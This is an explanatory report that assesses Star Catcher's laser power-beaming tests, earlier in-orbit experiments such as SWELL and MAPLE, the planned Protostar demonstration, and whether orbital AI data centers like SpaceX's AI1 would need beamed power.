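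No one can say which test was more efficient. DARPA's figure of more than 20 percent is the share of the laser's light that left the receiver as electricity. The earlier estimate for a Star Catcher node comes to 45 percent on the same measure, assuming that 90 percent of the light lands on the panel and half of that becomes electricity. DARPA's beam had to cross thick air near the ground, and its team built the receiver in about three months without trying to make it efficient, so 45 percent in a vacuum is still plausible. Star Catcher must have measured its efficiency at Kennedy, and that figure would be more useful to a customer than the record.

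The two receivers were also very different. DARPA's has a small opening that lets the laser in but very little light out. Inside, a curved mirror spreads the beam over dozens of solar cells. This design suits a military user who can choose the receiver, perhaps for a drone. Star Catcher used flat panels designed for sunlight, and getting 1.1 kilowatts from them is good evidence for its claim that customers won't need special equipment.

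The US Naval Research Laboratory measured the DARPA result, according to Mobility Engineering's *A New Record for Optical Power Beaming*. The laboratory was part of DARPA's team, so this wasn't a fully independent check. Star Catcher's release doesn't name any outside organization that measured the Kennedy result. There is no particular reason to doubt the Kennedy figure, since a kilowatt is easy to measure and a kilometer isn't far, but the company that reported it was about to look for investors.

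The claim covers only optical power transmission, a limit that some headlines left out. Microwave systems had passed a kilowatt by 1975, when a team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory sent a beam from a large dish at Goldstone, California, and got about 30 kilowatts of electricity from a receiver about 1.5 kilometers away. Lasers still deliver far less power, but they need much smaller equipment at both ends.

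### Tracking without a beam

The third test, Sextant Alpha, took place in orbit in late 2025 and didn't send power. Star Catcher ran its tracking and pointing software through Loft Orbital, which lets customers use satellites it already operates. The software used position data from two spacecraft to turn one of them, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *On-Orbit Precision Acquisition and Tracking Demonstrated by Star Catcher*. Star Catcher appears to have written the article, since it refers to "our orbital power grid".

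This was a sensible and cheap way to test pointing one moving spacecraft at another, which the ground tests had left out. Both spacecraft were moving at more than 7 kilometers per second, and the software had to predict the direction from one to the other and keep turning the satellite to match. Star Catcher describes the distances as representative of commercial power beaming, but gives no figures.

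It also doesn't give the pointing error, which is the most important figure. A good small satellite can hold its direction to about a hundredth of a degree. Over 1,000 kilometers, an error that size moves the beam about 175 meters, while a customer's panel might be 2 meters wide. Turning the whole satellite is therefore only the first stage of aiming. The final corrections would normally need a camera and a small, fast mirror, but the published description of Sextant Alpha covers only software.

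The test also couldn't confirm that a beam would have hit the target. Without a beam, engineers can compare the satellite's estimate of where it is pointing with where the target should be. But they can't detect a laser that sits slightly crooked in its mount, or a telescope that bends as one side warms in the Sun. With a beam, they would see either error as missing power at the target's solar panel.

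### Power beams in orbit before Protostar

The US Naval Research Laboratory was the first to send power by laser in space. Its experiment, the Space Wireless Energy Laser Link (SWELL), went to the International Space Station in March 2023. The laser and its receiver were 1.45 meters apart, and the receiver produced about 1.5 watts, enough for a small LED lamp. *First In-Space Laser Power Beaming Experiment Surpasses 100 Days* (Hamisevicz, 2023) reported that by the end of June, SWELL had operated for more than 100 days, almost without a break.

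SWELL's endurance is more impressive than its power. At 1.5 watts, a hundred days of continuous running adds up to about 13 megajoules, similar to the total Star Catcher reported from its much more powerful lasers at Kennedy. A customer in orbit would need a beam that works on every orbit for years, and SWELL is better evidence of long-term reliability than either ground record.

SWELL also provides a rare efficiency figure from orbit. About 11 percent of the energy at the start of the link came out as electricity at the end, more than ten times the team's goal. If that figure counts from the electricity that ran the laser, as is usual, SWELL drew about 14 watts to deliver 1.5. The estimate for a Star Catcher node assumed 22.5 percent for the same steps. With SWELL's efficiency, a node would deliver around 3 percent of the sunlight it collects instead of 7. SWELL was a small experiment that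 wasn't designed for high efficiency, so higher efficiency is probably possible, but the result suggests that reaching 22.5 percent would require good equipment at every step.

Engineers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) tested a microwave beam in the same year. Their experiment, MAPLE, had 32 small antennas on a thin, flexible sheet. It could focus the energy on either of two receivers, without moving any parts, by shifting the timing of the waves from each antenna. The receivers were about a foot away, according to Caltech. In *Wireless Power Transfer in Space using Flexible, Lightweight, Coherent Arrays* (2024), Ayling, Fikes and colleagues report peaks of 231 and 251 milliwatts, about a quarter of a watt and enough to light an LED. The antennas' amplifiers drew roughly 6.4 watts, so about 4 percent of that energy came out as electricity.

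MAPLE had trouble with heat. In its first test in orbit, the received power rose to about 250 milliwatts, then fell to 175 as the chips warmed up. After extensive tests in orbit and on the ground, the team concluded that the bond between the chips and the metal meant to cool them was probably damaged. Before launch, MAPLE had passed tests in a vacuum chamber that simulated the temperatures of orbit. Star Catcher's open-air tests at Kennedy can't rule out similar trouble.

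The Caltech team also pointed MAPLE's beam at a rooftop in Pasadena three times, and each time an antenna there picked up the signal. Ayling and colleagues call this detection rather than power transfer, because the receiver used more energy than it collected. They had predicted a signal of about a hundred-millionth of a billionth of a watt. The beam was many degrees wide, thousands of times wider than a power laser's would be, but during the final pass the spacecraft carrying MAPLE still couldn't stay aligned well enough to put the rooftop in the central part of the beam.

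### Why "first" needs a qualifier

These experiments limit what Star Catcher can claim for Protostar. SWELL had already beamed power by laser in space three years before *Star Catcher raises $65m to build power grid in space* (Rogerson, May 2026) wrongly described the coming mission as the "first-ever space-based optical power beaming demonstration". Rabie more carefully calls it the first use of lasers to beam energy between two *untethered* spacecraft in orbit. SWELL's laser and receiver were both fixed to the space station, and MAPLE's transmitter and receivers shared one box about the size of a large shoebox.

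Leong also requires the energy to be "measurable". Laser data links between satellites already carry a trace of energy from one free-flying spacecraft to another, so without a condition like this, Starlink would have been first, years earlier. "Usable" might be a better word, because a data receiver measures the light it gets but isn't powered by it.

Claims to be first are common in this field and often conflict. Ayling and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, MAPLE made the first documented wireless energy transfer in space. The Naval Research Laboratory says the first was its own LEctenna, a device that lit an LED with energy from radio waves on the space station in 2020. Japan had already tested microwave power transfer in 1993 with ISY-METS, an experiment on a rocket that left the atmosphere but didn't reach orbit.

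Protostar's claim is correct if it includes all three conditions: lasers, usable power, and two separate spacecraft in orbit. The separation matters most for a power grid. SWELL's engineers could align the laser and receiver before launch and bolt them in place, but a power node has to repeatedly locate and aim at the spacecraft it powers.

### What no test had combined

By October 2026, Star Catcher had separately collected sunlight, used lasers to produce a kilowatt from ordinary solar panels, and turned one satellite to follow another. It had not publicly reported doing all three with one machine. The Journal of Space Commerce lists sunlight collection and laser transmission as separate demonstrations, which suggests that the lasers at Kennedy ran on ordinary electricity. If so, Star Catcher had never powered its lasers with sunlight it had collected.

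Other companies had tried some of the missing combinations. Overview Energy, an American startup that wants to beam near-infrared light from satellites to solar farms on Earth, says it has transmitted energy from an airplane, so there was some precedent for a moving transmitter. But an airplane can land for repairs, and a solar farm is much easier to hit than a satellite because it stays in one place.

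Combining the parts creates problems that separate tests can't reveal. The collector has to face the Sun while the laser faces the customer, and the angle between them changes throughout the orbit. A motor that turns one can shake the other. Heat from the running lasers can bend the mounts that keep them aligned, so a beam might start on the customer's panel and drift off it after a minute. If this happened in orbit, Star Catcher's engineers would have to find the cause from a few sensor readings, without being able to touch the hardware.

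## What is Protostar meant to do in orbit?

Protostar is meant to release a small cubesat, find it again, and hold a laser beam on its solar panel while engineers measure how much electricity the panel produces. As of December 6, 2026, Star Catcher doesn't appear to have announced a result.

It is too early to conclude much from that. Antipov reported the day after the launch that beaming would follow commissioning, when engineers switch on and check a new satellite's systems, which can take weeks or months. Caltech launched MAPLE in January 2023 and announced its first power transfer about five months later. Reim reported in *Star Catcher Plans Orbital Power-Beaming Demo This Year* that Star Catcher wanted to run its demonstration before the end of 2026. Nine weeks after launch, it still had time. The US Space Force's public catalog of objects in orbit may provide an early hint, because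 it would probably list the cubesat separately once Protostar had released it.

In October 2025, Ahmad wrote that the first beam in orbit would go to a commercial satellite, but the target is now Star Catcher's own cubesat. This lets Star Catcher choose the sensors and start at short range, which should improve the measurements. But a customer's satellite would have been a stronger test of the claim that the service works with spacecraft that other companies designed. The cubesat's off-the-shelf panel only partly makes up for this, since Star Catcher presumably decided how to mount, wire and point it.

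Press coverage describes the order of the test but gives few numbers. Neither Antipov nor Rabie gives the size of the two spacecraft, the power of the laser, the planned distances or the number of attempts. It is also unclear how Protostar powers its beam. Rabie writes that the mission will test energy harvesting, and Reim writes that it should prove Star Catcher can redirect concentrated sunlight. Protostar might carry a small version of the planned lenses or run its laser from ordinary solar panels and a battery.

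The calculations below therefore use invented but reasonable values. The laser emits 100 watts of light at 850 nanometers through a 10-centimeter aperture. The cubesat's panel measures 20 by 30 centimeters and produces about 24 watts in direct sunlight.

### Release

The release largely determines how long the test can last. Standard cubesat dispensers push the satellite out with a spring at roughly 1 to 2 meters per second. A push of 1 meter per second forward along the orbit would raise the cubesat's orbit slightly, so each circuit would take about 2.3 seconds longer. At an orbital speed of 7.6 kilometers per second, the cubesat would fall about 17 kilometers further behind Protostar on every circuit, or 260 kilometers a day.

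That could be inconvenient, because a new cubesat may need several days to stop tumbling and make reliable radio contact, and by then it would be 1,000 kilometers away. A gentler push of 5 centimeters per second would separate the two by only about 13 kilometers a day. A sideways push would make the cubesat swing back and forth within about a kilometer of Protostar, although air drag would still slowly separate them. If either spacecraft has a thruster, Star Catcher could also keep the two at a set distance or bring them back to it.

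Some drift is useful because it could let engineers test a wide range of distances with a single release. Antipov reports that they will measure the power as the cubesat moves away and compare the readings with their calculations.

### Finding the cubesat and holding the beam on it

Protostar must find and follow the cubesat on its own, according to *«Розетка» в космосе* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.com. It could use satellite navigation data to point in roughly the right direction, and would probably use a camera and a small moving mirror for the final aim.

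The example laser's beam reaches only about 10 microradians to either side of its center. A good small satellite can hold its direction to within about 175 microradians, so the beam would usually miss without the mirror. Engineers could avoid the problem by widening the beam. At 1 kilometer, a beam wide enough to cover the whole pointing error would be only 35 centimeters across, and more than half of its light could still land on the panel. The example cubesat might then produce 30 watts without any fine aiming. An impressive result at 1 kilometer could therefore be very weak evidence that a node could hit a customer 1,000 kilometers away.

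Tracking is also easier because the two spacecraft are on nearly the same orbit. At a distance of 100 kilometers, the cubesat would move about 7 centimeters across Protostar's line of sight in the time light takes to travel there and back. The fast-crossing customer described earlier, 1,000 kilometers from its node, would move 33 meters. Protostar can test whether its camera, mirror and laser work together, but it will barely test aiming ahead of a moving target unless the cubesat drifts very far away.

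The next table shows what the example cubesat could receive with the beam at its narrowest and perfectly centered. It assumes that the panel converts half of the laser light.

| Distance | Width of the spot | Light on the panel | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.2 m | 80 watts | 40 watts |
| 100 km | 2 m | 6.5 watts | 3.3 watts |
| 1,000 km | 21 m | 0.07 watts | 0.03 watts |

Once the laser spot is much wider than the panel, doubling the distance cuts the power the panel receives to a quarter. If the readings follow this pattern over several days, they would be hard to explain by anything except the laser.

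### Separating laser power from sunlight

In sunlight, the cubesat's panel already produces far more power than a distant laser would add, and its output varies. Tilting the example panel 16 degrees away from the Sun reduces its output by about 1 watt, and sunlight reflected from Earth can add as much as 6 watts when the panel faces down. An extra watt from the laser could easily go unnoticed among these changes.

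An eclipse removes nearly all of this background. Even a full Moon would produce less than a ten-thousandth of a watt from the example panel, so a reading of a few hundredths of a watt would stand out. The cubesat also drains its battery during an eclipse, which leaves room for it to charge. A solar panel delivers power only when something draws it, so with a full battery the cubesat might record low power even though the beam was hitting the panel.

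But Protostar would be in the dark too, because the two spacecraft share almost the same orbit. At 100 kilometers apart, they enter Earth's shadow within about 13 seconds of each other. Protostar would have to run its laser from a battery. This is feasible, since a 100-watt beam lasting a full 36-minute eclipse would take about 120 watt-hours, as much as two laptop batteries hold. But the test would not show Protostar collecting sunlight and sending power at the same time, as a commercial node would have to.

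To show that the whole chain works at once, Star Catcher needs a run in sunlight with the laser switching on and off. If Protostar fires in an irregular pattern, engineers can look for the same pattern in the panel's output. Earth's reflected light and the cubesat's rotation wouldn't match it. Averaging over 100 cycles of the pattern would also reduce random error by a factor of ten. The best evidence would come from combining these runs with runs in eclipse, which would give a clean measurement of the power received.

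### What a convincing result would include

A wattage would be hard to judge without the distance and duration of the transmission. The distance shows how difficult the aiming was, and the duration shows whether Protostar held the beam on the panel or only swept it across. A run of many minutes would also reveal any heat problems like MAPLE's, which a reading of a few seconds would miss.

iXBT.com reports that engineers will measure how efficient the transfer is, but efficiency can be calculated in several ways. In the example at 100 kilometers, the panel turns 50 percent of the light that hits it into electricity. Its output is 3.3 percent of all the light the laser emits. If the laser converts half of its electricity into light, the panel's output is about 1.6 percent of the electricity the laser uses and about 0.5 percent of the sunlight needed to generate that electricity. A company could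 truthfully publish any of these figures. The last, the end-to-end efficiency, matters most for a grid.

Even so, a low end-to-end efficiency from Protostar would be only weak evidence against Star Catcher's plan. Most of the loss in the example occurs because the panel is small and the spot is wide, and a larger aperture would reduce that loss. It would be more useful to know whether the panel received as much power as the engineers had predicted, especially if Star Catcher published the prediction before the test.

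Star Catcher should also report its failed attempts. Three successes in five runs would be a promising start, but three in two hundred might mean the beam hit by luck.

### How the test could fail

Any of several different faults would leave the cubesat without laser power, so engineers would have to compare readings from both spacecraft to find the cause.

| Problem | What the data would probably show |
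|---|---|
| The cubesat stays in its dispenser | The release switch doesn't change, and Protostar's camera sees no second object |
| The cubesat's radio or computer fails | Protostar's camera sees the cubesat, but no readings arrive from it |
| The cubesat tumbles | The panel's output rises and falls regularly, in sunlight as well as under the laser |
| Protostar can't hold steady | The cubesat's image wanders in the camera, and the received power flickers |
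| Protostar loses track of its target | The cubesat leaves the camera's view, and the received power drops to zero |
| The laser is weak or dead | A light sensor beside the laser gives a low reading |
| The laser and camera don't point the same way | The camera and laser both seem to work, but the panel receives little or nothing |

Misalignment between the laser and camera is probably the most frustrating of these, because everything on Protostar would look normal. Vibration during launch could cause it. Engineers can often correct it from the ground by moving the beam in a widening spiral around the cubesat until the panel's output jumps, then adding that offset to every later aim. Satellites with laser data links use similar searches to find each other.

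The test could also work with a tumbling cubesat. A cubesat turning at 3 degrees per second rotates once every two minutes. If its panel swings through the beam on each turn, the panel would face within 60 degrees of Protostar for about 40 seconds at a time. That is long enough for a useful reading, although the average power would be about a third of what a steady panel receives. Most cubesats can slow their rotation with small electromagnets that push against Earth's magnetic field.

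A cubesat failure would limit the test more, because the main power readings come from the cubesat's panel. Protostar could still practice tracking, and its camera might detect laser light reflected from the target. That would show that the beam had hit, but not how much electricity the panel produced.

A partial success would still help Star Catcher's engineers. The company plans a series of flights to reduce technical risk in stages and is already developing a second orbital mission, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Star Catcher $65 Million Round Targets First-Ever Orbital Power Beaming Demonstration*. If Protostar tracked the cubesat for hours but its laser failed, the engineers could reuse the tracking system and concentrate on the laser. Investors and customers might be less forgiving, since they are waiting to see power delivered.

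### How much is a "measurable amount"?

Rabie writes that Protostar will attempt to beam "a measurable amount of power" to the cubesat. That could be very little power, since an inexpensive sensor can detect about a hundredth of a watt from a panel in the dark. Every result in the earlier table, from 0.03 to 40 watts, would qualify. Star Catcher could meet its stated goal with less power than SWELL's 1.5 watts on the space station.

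Even a very small power reading would be useful if the distance were long, because it would show that Protostar had found the cubesat and put a narrow beam on its panel. Receiving 1 watt at 500 kilometers would be much better evidence that a grid could work than receiving 30 watts at 1 kilometer.

A low-power test at 100 kilometers would provide almost no evidence about heat, because the example beam is less than a tenth as intense as sunlight at that distance and would hardly warm the panel. A good reading wouldn't confirm that ordinary panels can safely produce ten times their usual output. To test that, Protostar would have to light the small panel at ten times the intensity of sunlight, which would take more than 800 watts of light, and get rid of at least as much heat from its lasers.

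Selling kilowatts at a distance also requires a much larger aperture. To get 1 kilowatt from a customer's 4-square-meter panel 1,000 kilometers away, the example's 10-centimeter aperture would need a laser emitting about 46 kilowatts, because most of the light would miss the panel. A 1-meter aperture would need only about 2.5 kilowatts, but its beam would be ten times narrower, so a node would have to aim about ten times more precisely than the example Protostar. Protostar's pointing error may therefore be a better guide to the grid's prospects than the power its cubesat receives.

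## Would data centers in space need beamed power?

Most of the large computing satellites now planned wouldn't need beamed power, because they can carry enough solar panels and fly in orbits with nearly constant sunlight. A laser could be more useful to a small satellite that occasionally needs a lot of power, or to one that passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit. A laser can't help any of these satellites get rid of the heat from their chips, which they all have to do.

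### AI1, SpaceX's computing satellite

SpaceX unveiled AI1, the design for its first computing satellite, in June 2026. With its solar panels open, it would be 70 meters wide, wider than a Boeing 747, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). It would fly at 600 kilometers and supply its chips with 120 kilowatts continuously, or 150 at peak. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, compared this with a single Nvidia GB300 rack, a cabinet of AI chips rated at 140 kilowatts. The largest data centers on the ground hold thousands of such cabinets, so SpaceX would need thousands of satellites to match one of these data centers.

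AI1 would generate all of its own power. Kenney (2026), in *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*, reports that the solar array should produce 250 watts per square meter. At that rate, 150 kilowatts requires 600 square meters of panels, a little more than the area of two tennis courts. The array would convert about 18 percent of the sunlight that hits it, well below the 30 percent of a good triple-junction cell, which suggests that SpaceX plans to use cheaper silicon cells.

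The figures for AI1 are best read as targets, because no AI1 has flown yet. *Starmind AI1* (Schock, 2026) reports that Musk expects the first prototypes to launch in 2027 at the earliest. They would carry an adapted version of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin rack. SpaceX says it will need Starship, its largest rocket, to launch enough panels, radiators and chips. The company presented AI1 a few days before it first sold shares to the public, and TechSpot calls the announcement as much a sales pitch as a technical plan. SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for AI in orbit are unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

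### Permission for a million satellites

SpaceX wants to launch up to one million computing satellites, a planned constellation it named Starmind in June (Wall, 2026, *Another 'Star' is born*). On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' radio frequencies, authorized the plan. It was the first constellation of data centers the FCC had approved.

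*FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines in the authorization. SpaceX has to deploy one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the total by November 2035, half by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. If it deployed only the required 10 percent by the 2035 deadline, it would have to launch about 365 satellites a day for the next three years to meet the 2038 one. SpaceX had a little over 11,000 satellites in orbit at the time of the decision, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

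The FCC granted only part of the application and deferred the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026), so the authorization is weak evidence of how many satellites SpaceX will build. It allows SpaceX to start with a small number and gives the company seven years to launch the first one.

### Google and Starcloud

Google's test satellite for Project Suncatcher, MVP, shared Protostar's rocket and is already in orbit. Google built it with Planet, which operates Earth observation satellites, as Beals (2026) announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*. By the next day, Google had confirmed contact with the satellite, according to *Google Launches Project Suncatcher AI Satellite With SpaceX* (Quintet, 2026).

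MVP carries four of Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google wants to learn how well they withstand the stress of launch and the radiation and extreme temperatures of space, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Google originally planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027.

Google's long-term plan is to use a dawn-dusk orbit, but MVP's launch time suggests it is probably not in one. It lifted off from Vandenberg at 11:32 a.m., which was about 10:30 in local solar time. A rocket that flies south from there at that hour into a sun-synchronous orbit leaves its satellites crossing the equator at roughly 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. local solar time, while satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit cross at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. MVP therefore likely spends around 34 minutes of each orbit in Earth's shadow and needs a battery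 to keep working during that time. This is a normal compromise on a rideshare flight, and it doesn't matter much for a test of the chips.

Starcloud, an American startup, is the most relevant of the three companies because it has signed an agreement to buy power from Star Catcher. Its first satellite, Starcloud-1, launched in November 2025. It plans a much larger model, Starcloud-3, with 200 kilowatts of power, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*.

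On the earlier assumptions, a planned Star Catcher node that emits Ahmad's 100 kilowatts of laser light would give its customer 45 kilowatts of electricity, less than a quarter of what one Starcloud-3 would use. Starcloud would need four or five nodes at full power to run a single satellite. Its agreement with Star Catcher makes more sense as a source of extra or emergency power than as a main supply.

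### Nearly constant sunlight

Most plans for orbital data centers depend on the dawn-dusk orbit, in which the Sun is always to one side of the satellite. In its FCC application, SpaceX expected its sun-synchronous satellites to be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC Filings Outline Orbital AI Data Centers Built on Optical Mesh*.

The share of time a satellite spends in sunlight depends on its altitude. Earth's axis is tilted, and a sun-synchronous orbit doesn't pass exactly over the poles. Around one solstice each year, the two tilts add up and part of the orbit passes through Earth's shadow. At AI1's planned 600 kilometers, this would cause eclipses of up to about 20 minutes per orbit for roughly three months, and the satellite would be in sunlight about 96 percent of the year. The eclipses get shorter at higher altitudes and disappear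 at around 1,400 kilometers.

These seasonal eclipses might explain why AI1 has two power ratings. Suppose its array produces 150 kilowatts in sunlight and part of that charges a battery for a 20-minute eclipse. The rule from earlier, which ignores battery losses, gives a steady supply of

150 ÷ (1 + 20/77) ≈ 119 kilowatts

which is almost exactly AI1's continuous rating of 120. This could be a coincidence, since the satellite needs some power for equipment other than its chips and its panels will degrade with age. But it shows that 600 square meters of panel and a battery would be enough to keep AI1 running all year without outside help.

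Replacing those panels with a laser would be wasteful. At the 22.5 percent efficiency estimated earlier, a node with the same kind of solar cells as its customer needs about 4.4 times the panel area to supply the same power. To supply AI1's continuous 120 kilowatts, the nodes would need about 2,100 square meters of panels, compared with 480 on the satellite itself.

The loss would also remove much of the reason for computing in orbit. A solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit can be up to eight times as productive as one on Earth, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s next moonshot is putting TPUs in space with ‘Project Suncatcher’*, because it avoids night, clouds and air. If the electricity were sent by laser at 22.5 percent efficiency, that advantage would shrink to at most 1.8 times, and a company would have trouble covering its launch costs.

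### Orbits that pass through shadow

About half of SpaceX's satellites may not get constant sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, gives an example layout of 998,240 satellites, with 498,740 in sun-synchronous orbits and the other 499,500 in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, at altitudes of roughly 700 and 960 kilometers. An orbit with so little tilt can't follow the line between day and night, so a satellite there would pass through Earth's shadow on every circuit, for 19 to 35 minutes depending on the season and altitude. The FCC has since authorized six combinations of altitude and tilt, so the final split could be different.

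Crowding may be one reason not to put every satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit. In SpaceX's example, each sun-synchronous layer is a single ring of more than 11,000 satellites spaced about 4 kilometers apart. SpaceX also has competitors. Smith mentions a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centers. If the best orbits fill up, latecomers may have to use orbits that pass through Earth's shadow on every circuit, which would give Star Catcher more potential customers.

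But SpaceX already has another way to deal with eclipses. According to Converge Digest, its lower-tilt satellites are for load balancing, or shifting computing jobs around the constellation as power and demand change. A satellite entering Earth's shadow can pass its work by laser data link to one in sunlight. Sending a job takes far less energy than running it.

Many computing jobs can run anywhere, whereas a radar satellite has to be above the place it is observing, whatever the state of its battery. A job that uses many satellites close together is harder to move. Google's research describes a possible cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometer, according to Startuppedia. If such a cluster flew through Earth's shadow, all 81 would lose sunlight within about a third of a second of each other. Google's plan therefore depends more heavily on a dawn-dusk orbit than SpaceX's does.

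Moving the work would also leave chips idle during the 35-minute eclipse on every orbit, which is more than a third of the time. That is expensive, especially as SpaceX has said it can't get enough chips for its orbital plans, according to Kenney. A battery or a laser could keep the chips running.

To compare the options, suppose that a satellite like AI1 uses a steady 120 kilowatts and orbits at 600 kilometers, where the longest possible eclipse lasts about 35 minutes. It needs about 70 kilowatt-hours to get through an eclipse of that length. If it uses only a third of its battery's capacity each time, the battery must hold 210 kilowatt-hours. The table's figures for the laser are based on nodes that use the same kind of solar panels and are never idle, because they switch to another customer when one returns to sunlight.

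| How the operator handles eclipses | Extra solar panel per satellite | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 310 square meters | A battery of about 1.4 metric tons |
| Laser from power nodes | 780 square meters, on the nodes | Lasers, telescopes and about 120 square meters of radiator, on the nodes |
| Moving the work elsewhere | None | Chips that sit idle up to 37 percent of the time |

The battery's mass is the best argument for the laser. SpaceX gives AI1's power as about 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a satellite of around two tons, so the battery would increase its mass by well over half. A laser would remove nearly all of that extra mass from the customer's satellite, leaving only a reserve battery for a missed beam. But the equipment that supplies the power would still have to be launched, and the customer would pay for it through the price of the power.

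To power AI1 satellites by laser, Star Catcher would also have to launch almost one node for each satellite. One AI1 in eclipse would need the full output of nearly three of Ahmad's nodes, and each satellite is in the dark for a little over a third of the time. An operator could instead launch more computing satellites and leave each one idle in the dark.

AI1 would at least be an easy target. The 0.3-meter aperture from the earlier examples makes a spot about 7 meters wide at 1,000 kilometers, which would fit on one of AI1's solar wings with little waste. The light would also need to be only about 30 percent as intense as sunlight to produce 120 kilowatts if it were spread evenly over 600 square meters, so the panels would stay cool. Star Catcher would have to shape the beam to match the long, narrow wings, or use several beams.

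### Heat is a separate limit

More power for the chips means more heat to radiate away. A vacuum is a good insulator, so it is misleading to say, as Smith does, that orbital data centers don't need water for cooling because space is so cold. According to SatNews' *Why the Road to the Orbital Cloud Data Center* (2026), heat sets a hard limit on how much computing fits into a spacecraft. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reports that Google also lists heat among the engineering problems it still has to solve.

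A radiator at 27 °C sheds 830 watts per square meter, so a satellite that receives an extra 100 kilowatts needs about 120 more square meters of radiator, wherever the electricity comes from. A power node needs about as much to cool its lasers.

AI1's design includes up to 110 square meters of radiators, with pumps that circulate liquid coolant between them and the chips. At 27 °C the radiators would shed only about 91 kilowatts, so they have to run hotter. The formula used earlier for hot solar panels gives 48 °C for AI1's continuous 120 kilowatts and 67 °C for its peak of 150. Those temperatures are feasible for liquid-cooled chips, though the peak is close to the limit. The calculation assumes that both faces radiate and that 110 square meters is the area of one face. If it is the combined area of both, the radiators would have to run at 109 °C even at the continuous rating, which is much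 too hot.

If a laser added 100 kilowatts to AI1's normal 120, the same radiators would reach about 101 °C. SpaceX would have to roughly double their area to keep them at 48 °C. A customer that wants to run more chips than its solar panels can power must therefore plan for a larger radiator before launch. Star Catcher can offer more power to a satellite already in orbit, but the satellite's radiators may be too small to handle the extra heat.

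Hotter radiators can be smaller. At 60 °C, each square meter sheds about 1,250 watts, so an extra 100 kilowatts would need 80 square meters instead of 120. But the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and they become less reliable as they warm up. Sunlight and heat from Earth also warm the radiator, so a real one must be larger than these estimates. A dawn-dusk orbit also helps here, because the Sun stays on one side of the satellite, which can keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun.

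The heat limit matters much less in eclipse, so beamed power is easier to use as a replacement for sunlight than as an addition to it. A satellite built to use 120 kilowatts in sunlight already has radiators for 120 kilowatts. If a laser keeps the same chips running in the dark, the radiators have no extra heat to shed, and they may run a little cooler without sunlight.

### Small satellites and aging panels

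Small satellites with rare but long peaks in computing would probably benefit most from laser power. For example, an Earth observation satellite with 2 square meters of triple-junction panel produces about 800 watts in sunlight, but once a week it might need to run chips that use 2,000 watts for two hours to analyze a large set of images. Running the chips from a battery would take 4 kilowatt-hours. Even if the satellite can safely use 80 percent of the battery's capacity for such a rare event, the battery would weigh about 33 kilograms, more than a fifth of the mass of a 150-kilogram satellite.

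A laser could supply the 2,000 watts at about one and a half times the intensity of sunlight. The panel's calculated temperature would be about 41 °C in eclipse and 99 °C in sunlight, which is close to the limit for many small satellites. The beam would have to last for more than a full orbit of Earth, so several nodes would have to take turns. The satellite could leave out most of its battery, but it would still need about 2.4 square meters of radiator at 27 °C to cool its chips.

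Short peaks need less radiator capacity. If the chips need an extra 1,500 watts for ten minutes, they release 900 kilojoules of additional heat, enough to warm 50 kilograms of aluminum by about 20 °C. The body of the satellite could absorb that heat and release it slowly afterwards. But a short peak also needs a much smaller battery. Ten minutes at 2,000 watts takes about 330 watt-hours, and a battery large enough to supply that on every orbit would weigh around 7 kilograms. Most designers would probably choose the battery, because it would always be available.

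Small satellites are also hard to supply efficiently. With the 0.3-meter aperture, a 2-square-meter panel would catch only about a fifth of the light at 1,000 kilometers, so the node would have to emit around 21 kilowatts to deliver 2 kilowatts. AI1's much larger wings would catch nearly all of the same beam. Unless Star Catcher builds much wider apertures, its technology will work best with large satellites, which have the least use for it.

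Beamed power could also extend the life of an old satellite. If a 1,500-watt satellite loses 15 percent of its output over several years, a laser has to replace only 225 watts, and the radiators can already handle the full 1,500. The beam would be too weak to damage the panels. Satellite makers normally fit extra panels to allow for aging, so most operators would need beamed power only after the satellite had passed its planned lifetime. The owner of an expensive telescope or radar might want to keep it running that long. Operators of AI satellites have less reason to keep old hardware, because new chips do much more work per watt.

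### What has SpaceX said about beamed power?

SpaceX doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about using beamed power for its computing satellites. Its documents describe satellites that power themselves. In *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its FCC application, SpaceX says it chose its orbits partly to maximize the time its satellites can generate solar power. It also plans different hardware for different orbits, so the satellites that pass through shadow might get larger batteries. ISS Tracker's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation* quotes a passage from the application about "directly harnessing near-constant solar power".

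This silence doesn't prove that SpaceX has ruled out beamed power, because the FCC application mainly concerns radio frequencies, orbits and debris, and Star Catcher's customers would need no special receiver that SpaceX would have to describe. SpaceX's spending on solar panels is better evidence that it has. According to TechSpot, it plans to make AI1's panels at a new 11-million-square-foot factory in Bastrop, Texas. If SpaceX can make panels on that scale and launch them on its own rockets, it has little reason to buy power from a startup.

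Space War's May commentary *Beyond The Data Center* (2026) argues that SpaceX's application makes more sense as a plan for an orbital power grid than as one for AI. It cites features such as the sun-synchronous orbits and near-constant sunlight, but a data center that makes its own power would benefit from those too. Less than three weeks later, SpaceX presented AI1 with a rack of AI chips on board and described no equipment for sending power elsewhere.

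## How do lasers carry data between satellites?

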